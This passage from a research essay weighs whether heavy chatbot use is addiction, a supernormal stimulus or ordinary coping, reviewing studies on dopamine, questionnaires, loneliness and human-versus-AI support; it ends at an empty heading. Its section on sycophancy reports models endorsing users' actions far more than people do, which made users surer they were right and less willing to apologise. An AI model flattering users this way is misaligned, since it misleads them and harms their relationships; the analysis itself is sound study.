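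In support of their reading, Niv and her colleagues note that the slow rise was small or absent when the picture disappeared some time before the juice was due, although the monkeys should have been at least as uncertain. They also argue that activity that builds up after a cue, and that the cue does not predict, cannot explain an earlier decision to gamble.

The evidence from people is less direct. Schultz and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which players bet on which of two cards would be higher. While players waited for the second card, activity in several brain regions was greatest when the odds were even. The scanner measured blood oxygen, so it could not show how much dopamine the players released. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports a study that estimated dopamine release in people with gambling disorder. Release was highest in those who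 picked the good decks of cards at a middling rate, which fits a link between dopamine and uncertainty in that group. Both studies used gambling tasks, which are very different from asking a chatbot for comfort.

### The four "dark addiction patterns"

Shen and Yoon applied this research to chatbots in a 2025 conference paper. According to Iyer's *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), they surveyed earlier work on addiction and examined the interfaces of eight products: Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. They identified four "dark addiction patterns".

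| Pattern | What Shen and Yoon observed | How they think it works |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable replies | A reply may please or disappoint the user | Uncertainty about the reward increases dopamine release, as on a slot machine |
| Immediate, visual presentation | Five products show replies word by word and two fade them in | The moving text is a cue that a reward is coming |
| Notifications | Some companions, such as those on Character.AI, can start a conversation and alert the user by email | The user feels that the chatbot cares, and the alert triggers dopamine release |
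| Empathetic and agreeable replies | ChatGPT often agrees whether or not the user is right, and Replika uses language that makes users feel heard | Feeling validated makes dependence more likely |

Shen and Yoon inferred these effects on dopamine from research on other activities and did not measure dopamine in chatbot users. Their review identifies features worth testing, but it can't show that any of them makes people use a chatbot more, let alone against their own wishes.

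The word-by-word display also has a technical explanation. A language model generates text a small piece at a time, and showing each piece as it arrives means the user doesn't have to wait at a blank screen. The display may still act as a cue. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* explains that dopamine released in response to a cue normally helps to bridge the delay before a reward, and that without this release, a delay of even a few seconds would make the reward less effective. Moving text could be such a cue for a chatbot's reply, but so could any other sign that an answer is coming.

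### Testing the slot-machine comparison

Two of the four patterns conflict. If a chatbot reliably agrees with its users, someone who comes for agreement gets it nearly every time. That is close to continuous reinforcement, the schedule that produces the least persistence once rewards stop.

Other supporters of the addiction view describe the same reliability. The Psychiatric Times commentary calls chatbots "always agreeable, always helpful, always validating". Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people may prefer ChatGPT to human company because it offers "consistent and predictable interactions".

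The variance of the reward shows how much this matters. If a reward worth 1 arrives with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.0475 when p is 0.95. The table also gives the number of failures after which an animal would give up under the 1 per cent rule above. The probabilities are illustrative, since the real ones depend on what each user finds rewarding.

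| Chance that a try is rewarded | Variance | Failures in a row before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 44 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2 |

A chatbot that validates 95 per cent of messages has less than a fifth of the uncertainty of a coin toss, and its users should lose interest soon after the validation stops. The table also shows that a machine that pays on one try in ten produces far more persistence than a coin toss, although it is less uncertain, at least if every prize is the same size. Evidence that uncertain rewards affect dopamine would therefore not establish that chatbot users persist like gamblers, nor would evidence of such persistence establish the effect on dopamine, though people often treat the two claims as one.

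Users' own accounts of their habits also fit the slot machine comparison poorly. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive, many of whom reported symptoms such as relapse. It sorted most of the accounts into three types. In "escapist roleplay", users become absorbed in fictional worlds. With a "pseudosocial companion", they become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and in an "epistemic rabbit hole", they ask question after question.

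Across these three types, 93 entries mentioned a design feature that contributed to the problem. Customisation came up in 32 of them, the limitless supply of topics and characters in 27, agreeableness in 18, constant availability in 12 and instant feedback in 4. Unpredictable replies do not appear as a category, even though the researchers drew on the four earlier patterns when they coded the features. They attribute part of the appeal of companions to a "predictable and resolute positivity". They call the common thread the "AI Genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. This is very different from a slot machine, which gives users what they want only occasionally and unpredictably.

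These are self-reports from people who had already decided they were addicted, and people are not always good judges of what reinforces their behaviour. A gambler may talk about the thrill of a big win and never mention the unpredictable timing of the payouts. One Reddit user did blame "the variety of new responses", which is close to the idea of an unpredictable reward.

The addiction view can survive even if the comparison with slot machines fails. A smoker gets nicotine from almost every cigarette, so a reward can be both reliable and addictive. Shen and her colleagues rely on a general theory of addiction by the psychologist Durand Jacobs, in which relief from an unpleasant state, like pleasure, can maintain a behaviour. A lonely person who feels better every time they open a companion app fits that theory. The ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder also don't depend on how rewards arrive.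 But without the slot machine comparison, supporters of the addiction view lose the best-known explanation of why chatbot use should be hard to stop, and they have to show impaired control and harm directly.

### Variation in the quality of replies

Supporters also have a good argument that chatbots, like slot machines, can reward people unpredictably. People want more than agreement from a chatbot, and the quality of its replies can vary a great deal even when their agreeableness does not. A companion chatbot may be affectionate every evening but say something surprisingly perceptive only now and then.

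The monkey experiment gives this some support, because the slow dopamine activity also appeared when juice was certain and only the size of the drop varied. If a chatbot's replies are always welcome, but half are worth 0.5 to the user and half are worth 1.5, the variance is 0.25. That is the same as for a coin toss worth 0 or 1, while the average reward is twice as high. So a chatbot that never disagrees could still be as unpredictable as a coin toss, if its users care enough about the difference between a good reply and a dull one.

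Regenerating replies is even more like playing a slot machine. Many chatbots have a button that produces a new answer to the same message. If one answer in five is good enough and each attempt is independent, the user presses the button five times on average, but needs more than ten presses about one time in nine. This is a variable-ratio schedule in the strict sense. Yankouskaya and colleagues have something similar in mind when they warn that users may compulsively check for better results, although this is hard to reconcile with their description of ChatGPT as predictable. Some of the Reddit users in the study by Shen and colleagues kept several conversations going at once with different versions of the same character, and others could not resist trying new ideas for stories.

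Image generators vary in the same way. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing instructions for an image model. The same instruction could produce noticeably different pictures, so the researchers generated ten pictures from each instruction and averaged their similarity to the target.

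Their results also point to a difference from gambling, since a slot-machine player can't improve the odds by practising. People who used a newer model got closer to the target, and about half of that improvement came from changes in how they wrote their instructions. Someone who makes twenty versions of a picture may be learning a skill, or may just care about the picture. The experiment can't distinguish this kind of persistence from compulsion, because the researchers required at least ten attempts and paid a bonus for the best results.

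No published experiment appears to have varied only the unpredictability of a chatbot's replies and then measured how often people returned. Researchers could give two groups replies of the same average quality, with consistent replies for one group and a mixture of excellent and poor ones for the other. After a few weeks, they could make everyone's replies mediocre. If the variable-reward account is right, people in the mixed group should visit more often and take longer to stop using the chatbot, and more of them should exceed limits they had set for themselves. Until someone runs such a study, the slot-machine comparison is a plausible hypothesis about regenerating replies and images, but a weak one about validation.

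### Instant availability

Reliable rewards can still be tempting if they come at once. Psychologists often describe the effect of waiting with a formula that James Mazur developed in experiments with pigeons:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the value of a reward received immediately, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The constant k measures impatience. Value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, a pattern economists and psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

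Suppose someone is upset and can write either to a chatbot, which replies in three seconds, or to a friend, who replies in an hour. With an illustrative k of 0.1 per minute, the chatbot's reply keeps 99.5 per cent of its value (1/1.005), while the friend's keeps 14 per cent (1/7). The friend's reply would have to be worth about seven times as much as the chatbot's to be equally attractive.

This result depends heavily on k:

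| k per minute | Value left after three seconds | Value left after an hour | Times more the friend's reply must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 14% | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 94% | 1.06 |

When researchers ask people to choose between money now and money later, they often find discount rates (k) closer to 0.01 per day, at which an hour's wait barely reduces a reward's value. A distressed person probably discounts comfort more steeply than money, but researchers would need to measure how much more steeply before the formula could explain chatbot use.

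The example also leaves out how much the friend's reply is worth to begin with. A few words from someone who knows the history and chose to answer may easily be worth seven times as much as a chatbot's paragraph. The delay is also uncertain, since the friend might answer within two minutes or not until the next day. And a person can often message the friend and talk to the chatbot while waiting, so the chatbot need not replace the friend.

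Speed alone cannot explain why people choose a chatbot over other things on their phones, since games, videos and search results also appear within seconds. Speed may matter most when the alternative is slow. One Reddit user in the study by Shen and colleagues felt anxious about going back to Google because "blog posts take ages to get to the point".

The formula is more useful for explaining why people break their own resolutions. If k is still 0.1 per minute and the friend's reply is worth three times the chatbot's, then with the phone in hand, the chatbot's reply is worth 0.995 and the friend's 3/7, or 0.43, so the person opens the chatbot. At lunchtime, both rewards are hours away, so the extra hour's wait for the friend hardly matters and the person prefers the friend. With these numbers, the preference switches about 20 minutes before the moment of choice. Someone can therefore sincerely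 plan each day to contact a friend and still end up talking to a chatbot each evening.

That pattern resembles compulsive use, but it is not enough to show addiction, because people also reverse their plans over snacks and alarm clocks. In this example, a forced wait of about 13 minutes before the chatbot's first reply would make the two options equally attractive, and a longer wait would lead the person to choose the friend. Researchers could test this by adding random waits of different lengths to both flattering and blunt chatbots. If short waits sharply reduce the visits that people had meant to avoid, and flattery makes little difference, then the chatbot's speed matters more than what it says.

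## The view that heavy use is ordinary use, coping or attachment

Sceptics accept that some people spend hours a day with a chatbot and miss it when it is gone, but they doubt that this is a disorder or that a theory of exaggerated signals is needed to explain it. A translator may use a chatbot all day because it saves her work, while a widower may use one because his evenings are empty, and may grow fond of it.

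### The "AIholic" critique

By early 2025, researchers had designed at least four questionnaires to measure addiction to ChatGPT. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object that all four were modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble coping with work, study or relationships). They argue that research on chatbots has not produced this evidence. They compare the alarm to earlier moral panics about new technologies, and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

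Psychologists had a similar argument about the internet a decade earlier. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* describes much of the research on new addictions as a "me too" approach, in which researchers look for similarities with disorders in the diagnostic manuals. This method is nearly circular. If researchers rewrite the criteria for drug addiction as questions about chatbots, some chatbot users will meet them, but that is little evidence that the two conditions are alike.

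The comparison with past panics is weaker because some proposed addictions have turned out to deserve the label. Studies found many similarities between gambling disorder and substance addiction, and in 2013 American psychiatrists put the two in the same chapter of their diagnostic manual.

### How a questionnaire can make a tool look like a disorder

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) counts at least seven such questionnaires and quotes an item from one: "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". People answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), but the item does not record why they would be anxious. A translator with a contract due tomorrow might well choose 7, and she would probably give the same answer about her laptop.

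Adding up several such items can make the problem worse. Another scale has one question each on six signs of addiction, which people answer from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Suppose the translator and a student answer like this:

| Subject of the question | Translator | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | 5 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 5 |
| Using it to change mood | 3 | 3 |
| Tolerance | 5 | 2 |
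| Discomfort without it | 5 | 3 |
| Conflict or impairment | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The translator thinks about the chatbot all day because it is part of her job, and her hours have risen because she keeps finding new uses for it. The student has tried to stop, can't, and is failing a course, yet both get the same total score. Researchers could tell the two apart by requiring high scores for loss of control and impairment, whatever the total. Some evidence for this approach comes from research on social media. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025) examined two widely used scales and reached the conclusion in its title.

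Many studies also measure something other than what they set out to measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared each study's definition with its questions. Of the 15 studies that treated the problem as addiction or compulsive use and had questions that could be classified, only seven mainly measured addiction or compulsive use. One of the others combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", but agreeing with the second statement may show only that a person finds ChatGPT useful. Several research teams had adapted scales for smartphones or social media, and one had borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

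These faults make it hard to trust estimates of how many people are addicted, but they do not show that nobody has lost control. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe. Failed attempts to cut down were common (65.8 per cent), and students kept relying on chatbots despite seeing the harm to their studies. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, although here it is self-reported. Unreliable internet access also encouraged binges, so some heavy sessions may have been students using the connection while they had it.

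### Impram and Szabo's review

Researchers use "attachment" as loosely as "addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo applied strict definitions of both terms.

A person counts as attached only if they show all four markers De Freitas used, so liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. Someone who relies on a chatbot for reassurance meets the definition of problematic use only if they show at least one of its signs, which are close to the core features of gaming disorder in ICD-11.

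Impram and Szabo examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. They concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies did not show either attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent said they were lonely and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Feeling supported is only part of attachment. A single survey also can't show whether Replika eased the students' loneliness or whether lonely students were more likely to choose it.

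De Freitas came to the opposite conclusion about attachment. He wrote specifically about companion apps, while Impram and Szabo also included robots and older chatbots with scripted replies, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rest is due to differences in how much evidence each side requires.

The review has serious limits. The detailed logs of the original database search did not survive, so nobody can check which studies the authors screened out. They later verified each included study against published records, dropped a dissertation and a healthcare survey, and added a study they had overlooked, but the set is still not exhaustive and stops at 2025. A lack of proof that people are addicted is also weak evidence that they are not, especially if few studies looked for the signs. For example, a study that never observes people without their chatbot can't detect withdrawal or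 separation distress.

Even when researchers observe distress, they disagree about what it means. After Replika removed erotic role play, users described grief, anger and loss, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) allows for that reading but says distress may also be an expected response when a service people rely on suddenly ends or gets worse. On that view, the company's treatment of its customers may be a bigger problem than the customers' attachment.

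### Coping with an existing problem

In *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2014), Daniel Kardefelt-Winther proposed "compensatory internet use" as an alternative to the concept of internet addiction. On this account, people go online to escape problems in their lives or to relieve a low mood, sometimes with bad results. He argued that researchers trying to explain heavy use of a technology should therefore start with what is wrong in the person's life. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) similarly treats intimacy with a companion app as a way of coping with loneliness. It uses a survey of 277 active users to examine how this intimacy varies with attachment style and age.

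Chatbot use and depression can be correlated in a survey even if chatbot use has no effect on depression. Suppose loneliness has a correlation of 0.5 with chatbot use and 0.6 with depression. If loneliness is the only thing linking use and depression, they will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A researcher who measured only use and depression might conclude that chatbots make people depressed. Among people who were equally lonely, the correlation would disappear.

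The compensatory account predicts that loneliness or some other problem precedes heavy use. People who become heavy users should on average have been lonelier beforehand than similar people who don't, except for those who use chatbots mainly as tools. This fits a study of Chinese adolescents, described by Vasiliu, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape or for company helped to explain the link, while using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. However, the researchers measured dependence with questions adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, so it is unclear how much of the dependence was harmful.

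The account is less definite about how loneliness changes after people start using a chatbot. They should become less lonely if it helps and stay about as lonely if it only distracts them, but they could become lonelier if it replaces their friends. Since Kardefelt-Winther allows for bad results, none of these outcomes would refute him.

A better test of the coping explanation is whether use falls when the original problem eases. Someone who downloads a companion app after a break-up should use it less after making new friends. If they still spend as many hours on it and keep failing to cut down, coping no longer explains the behaviour. People who depend on a chatbot for company should also feel at least as lonely after losing access to it. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which regular users felt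 less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants, but most of them had used AI mainly for everyday work.

In 2017 Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed that a behaviour should not count as an addiction if it is a coping strategy. This goes too far, because plenty of people start drinking to calm their nerves and become alcoholics. We can't tell whether someone can stop using a chatbot just from knowing that they turned to it to cope.

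### Rare and early cases

Researchers who find harm reasonably reply to the sceptics that most users can be fine while a few are in serious trouble. The Psychiatric Times commentary compares chatbots to drugs that many people take without becoming addicted but that destroy the lives of others. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, write that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people by reinforcing harmful beliefs and, in rare cases, may contribute to psychotic symptoms.

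Ordinary surveys would easily miss such cases. Vasiliu puts the number of people who use generative AI chatbots at more than 987 million. If one in 10,000 of them had a severe problem, almost 100,000 people would be affected. Yet a random sample of 3,843 users, the size of the largest sample in the review by Dagnino and colleagues, would have only about a one in three chance (1 − 0.9999³⁸⁴³ ≈ 0.32) of including even one of them.

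Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and leave out romance, and he improved over the next ten days. A researcher looking only for heavy users might have overlooked him, because two hours a day is unremarkable. He improved without giving up the chatbot, which suggests that the romantic role play mattered more than chatbot use itself, but a single case can't establish this because he might have recovered anyway.

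Strict criteria can also delay diagnosis. A student can fail a year in less than the twelve months that ICD-11 normally requires for gaming disorder, although clinicians can shorten this period when symptoms are severe. However, *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026) cites a five-year study in which episodes of excessive behaviour were often transient, so early diagnosis would label many people who would have recovered without help.

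Vasiliu compromises by leaving the diagnosis open but asking patients about loss of control, impairment, emotional reliance, and continued use despite known harm. This seems sensible, because a clinician can help someone who sleeps badly after late-night conversations without deciding whether they have an addiction. It also separates harm from addiction, which people tend to confuse in alarming cases. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion can do great harm in one evening to someone who could easily stop using it, which is a reason to make chatbots safer but not evidence of addiction.

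### Where the three views make different predictions

All three views are consistent with lonely people using chatbots heavily, so that finding alone does little to show which view is right. They differ more on the following points.

| Question | Supernormal stimulus | Behavioural addiction | Ordinary use, coping or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if replies become more validating than a good friend's, with all else equal? | People return more often | Little change if the speed and pattern of rewards stay the same | Little change unless the replies also help more |
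| Do people respond more strongly to a chatbot than to an equally attentive and available person? | Yes | No firm prediction | No |
| Who becomes a heavy user? | Many kinds of people, including those with good company | People who lose control over their use | People with a practical use for it, an existing problem or a bond with a companion |
| What happens over several months? | Use stays high while the validation stays exaggerated | Attempts to cut down fail, even if enjoyment fades | Use rises and falls with the need or the bond |
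| What happens when people stop? | No firm prediction | Withdrawal, often followed by relapse | Inconvenience, a return of the original problem, or grief for a companion |

The first row applies to the reinforcement version of the addiction view. In the version where relief maintains the habit, more validating replies could also bring people back more often if they give more relief. Researchers would then have to look at whether people return against their own intentions.

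Grief and withdrawal can feel alike, but a substitute should relieve withdrawal more than grief. A smoker who runs out of one brand will usually settle for another. Likewise, if people miss chatbots in general, a similar chatbot should relieve most of their distress, whereas someone grieving for a particular companion may find no comfort in a replacement.

The same person can also fit different views at different times. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) argues that a user's response depends on personality, circumstances and past conversations, and can change as the conversations accumulate. A lonely student might open a companion app to get through a bad month, come to prefer its praise to her friends' teasing, and find a year later that she can't stop. A survey in the first month would support the coping account, while one a year later would support the addiction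 account, so researchers need to follow the same people over time.

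## Whether people respond more strongly to a chatbot than to a person

The banded rod counts as supernormal because gull chicks pecked it more than they pecked a model of a gull's head. The natural counterpart of a validating chatbot is another person, so a study can test whether the chatbot is supernormal only if it compares responses to the chatbot with responses to a person. The choice of person also matters, because a close friend, a paid stranger and an advice columnist are very different comparisons. Most researchers have used strangers.

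### How often models take the user's side

A chatbot's approval is exaggerated only if chatbots endorse people's behaviour more readily than other people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared answers from 11 models with human answers. An automated grader picked out the replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of those replies that were endorsements.

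On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so "48% more". This almost certainly means 48 percentage points more, or about 87 per cent, because the paper's chart gives each model's difference from the 39 per cent baseline. A relative increase of 48 per cent would give 58 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

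The third set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts. The forum did so in 0 per cent, because the researchers chose only posts where it had ruled against the writer. They also checked the forum's verdicts against those of paid online workers, and the result held.

The human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who write for an audience may be blunter than a friend would be in private. The models clearly endorse more than these advisers do, but nobody has measured how much more they endorse than a friend would.

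### Flattery in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how far the flattering replies moved people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

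| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

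The effects were weaker in the live chat, where people knew the whole story and cared about the outcome, but they were all in the same direction. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received a critical one. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

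This is evidence for the fourth check, that the response is harmful. But the experiments measured intentions after a single session, and nobody had judged who was right in the real conflicts. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to.

The results on trust and return show that people prefer a flattering AI to a critical one, but not that they prefer an AI to a person. The comparison had no neutral midpoint, because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval, so a dislike of criticism could explain the whole difference. The third check requires the response to keep rising beyond the approval a person would normally give, and an experiment with only two levels can't test that.

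The second experiment came closer to comparing a chatbot with a person. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had. The human label raised people's intention to return by 0.67 points and their trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points. Flattery raised them by 0.96 and 0.68 points. If the effects add up, people's intention to return would be only about 0.3 points higher for a flattering AI than for a critical human, which is well within the margin of error.

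These figures also bear on the objection that approval counts only when it comes from someone who could have withheld it. People valued the same words less when they thought a machine had produced them, but the flattery made them just as sure they were right whether it was labeled as coming from a machine or a person.

### Better replies from a less popular source

Several teams have compared AI replies with replies written by people. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people judged replies to descriptions of someone else's experience. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies the AI had written.

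Yet people often choose a human over an AI when given the choice. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, repeatedly asked participants to choose between a reply from a person and one from an AI. In three studies with imagined situations, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. In a fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives and chose the human for 58 per cent of them. They still rated the AI's replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard.

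That advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 points when Wenger and colleagues used replies selected for their quality, some of them written by crisis responders, although the situations also changed. Much of the AI's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with people who are not especially good at comforting strangers.

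Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants found identical replies more supportive when they believed a person had written them. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, participants were willing to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI's at once. This suggests that speed alone doesn't decide where people go for comfort.

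The clearest case of an AI producing a stronger social signal than people do comes from participants who were misled into believing the AI was human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students swap answers to questions with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half the partners were real students, and half were characters invented by a Google model. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the invented characters (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than to the real students (3.85). In small talk there was no clear difference. Telling participants that the partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of partner.

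The invented characters revealed more about themselves than the real students did, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. If the characters exaggerated anything, it was self-disclosure, and validation had little to do with it. Only six partners of each kind answered the personal questions, so a few reserved students could also have lowered the human average.

### Loneliness after a chat and after two weeks

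*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that chatting with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with a person. De Freitas and three colleagues recruited people online and had them spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness scores fell by 6.8 points among people who chatted with the AI and 7.1 points among those who chatted with a person, both about a quarter of a standard deviation. Scores rose by 4.9 points among people who did nothing.

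The researchers analysed only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group. That is too few to establish that the two treatments work equally well, though enough to show that neither was far better. They excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the main results held when they put those people back. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is several generations old, and a current model might do better.

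Participants also felt less lonely after the chatbot than they had predicted, while their predictions about the human were about right. This is the opposite of wanting something more than one enjoys it. In a follow-up with no human partner for comparison, people who used a chatbot every day for a week felt some relief after each session, but the relief did not build up from day to day.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a human texting partner in a longer trial, the peer-texting study that De Freitas mentions. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a fellow student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one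 sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent in the group with a human partner and by about 2 per cent in each of the other two, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Students benefited less from chatting with Sam, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, so the amount of contact doesn't explain the result. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood in the short term, which fits the result of the 15-minute experiment. The researchers suspect that students also need to give support, and students offered Sam far less than they offered each other.

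The students' actions afterwards are more relevant to the supernormal view because they are evidence of wanting. A third of those with a human partner exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few of the others kept chatting with Sam.

The comparison was uneven because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and because a fellow student can offer things that a chatbot can't, such as an invitation to a party. Sam, the chatbot, ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and lacked the romance and role play that attract many people to companion apps. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

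### When people choose the chatbot

Newer experiments are more favourable to chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Across three studies, 63 to 76 per cent chose the AI, and these people expected a stranger to be much more judgemental than the AI.

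In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with an AI or with another participant, regardless of which they had chosen. They told both kinds of partner to be supportive and empathetic, and both were available immediately. These two studies are therefore a fairer test than most of whether people respond more strongly to a chatbot than to an equally attentive and available person.

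People's responses depended on which kind of partner they had wanted beforehand. Among those who had chosen the AI, the ones who got it enjoyed the chat more than those who got a person, by over a point on the rating scale, and were more eager to continue. Those who had chosen a human showed no clear difference between partners, except that they were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. An automated rating found the AI equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference seems to come from the people rather than the replies. This fits a learned preference better than a fixed instinct.

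Shi and colleagues also asked which partner people would choose next time. The figures for "before" follow from the sizes of their groups.

| Assigned partner | Chose the AI before the chat | Chose the AI after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Participants shifted 16 points towards people after talking to a stranger for five minutes, but only 2 points towards AI after talking to an AI for the same time. The study had no group that didn't chat, so some of this shift may have happened anyway. But participants who talked to a stranger found human listeners less judgemental than they had expected, which suggests that part of the AI's initial appeal came from a mistaken fear of being judged by people.

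Longer use did shift preferences towards AI. In a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25 to 32 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82 to 77 per cent (people could pick both). The change was larger among those told to discuss personal topics, and did not appear among those given impersonal topics. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to favour AI at the end, but this may be because people who share more problems also receive more validation. No group talked daily to a human, so the study can't show whether talking to a person would have produced a faster shift in that person's favour.

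The question in that study did not limit "human" to strangers, which may be why so many more people chose a human. A 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, also compared chatbots with friends. According to De Freitas's summary, 31 per cent rated conversations with AI companions as at least as satisfying as those with human friends. A third had chosen a companion over a person for a conversation about something important. The 31 per cent includes teenagers who saw no difference, so fewer than a third preferred conversations with the AI. The survey doesn't show whether those teenagers had unusually good chatbots or unusually unrewarding friends.

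### The checks that chatbots pass and fail

Chatbots pass the first of the four checks for a supernormal stimulus. When Cheng and colleagues varied how far replies endorsed the user, people trusted the more flattering adviser more and were more willing to return to it. Chatbots have not passed the second check, which requires people to respond more strongly to a chatbot than to a person. People often prefer an AI's words, but they value the same words more when they come from a human, and Li's students dropped the more empathetic partner.

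People who already want to talk to an AI are the exception, and they respond more strongly to it than to a supportive stranger. They mostly choose it to avoid being judged, so their preference fits the coping account at least as well as it fits the idea of an exaggerated signal.

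## What happened when a trial varied a chatbot's warmth

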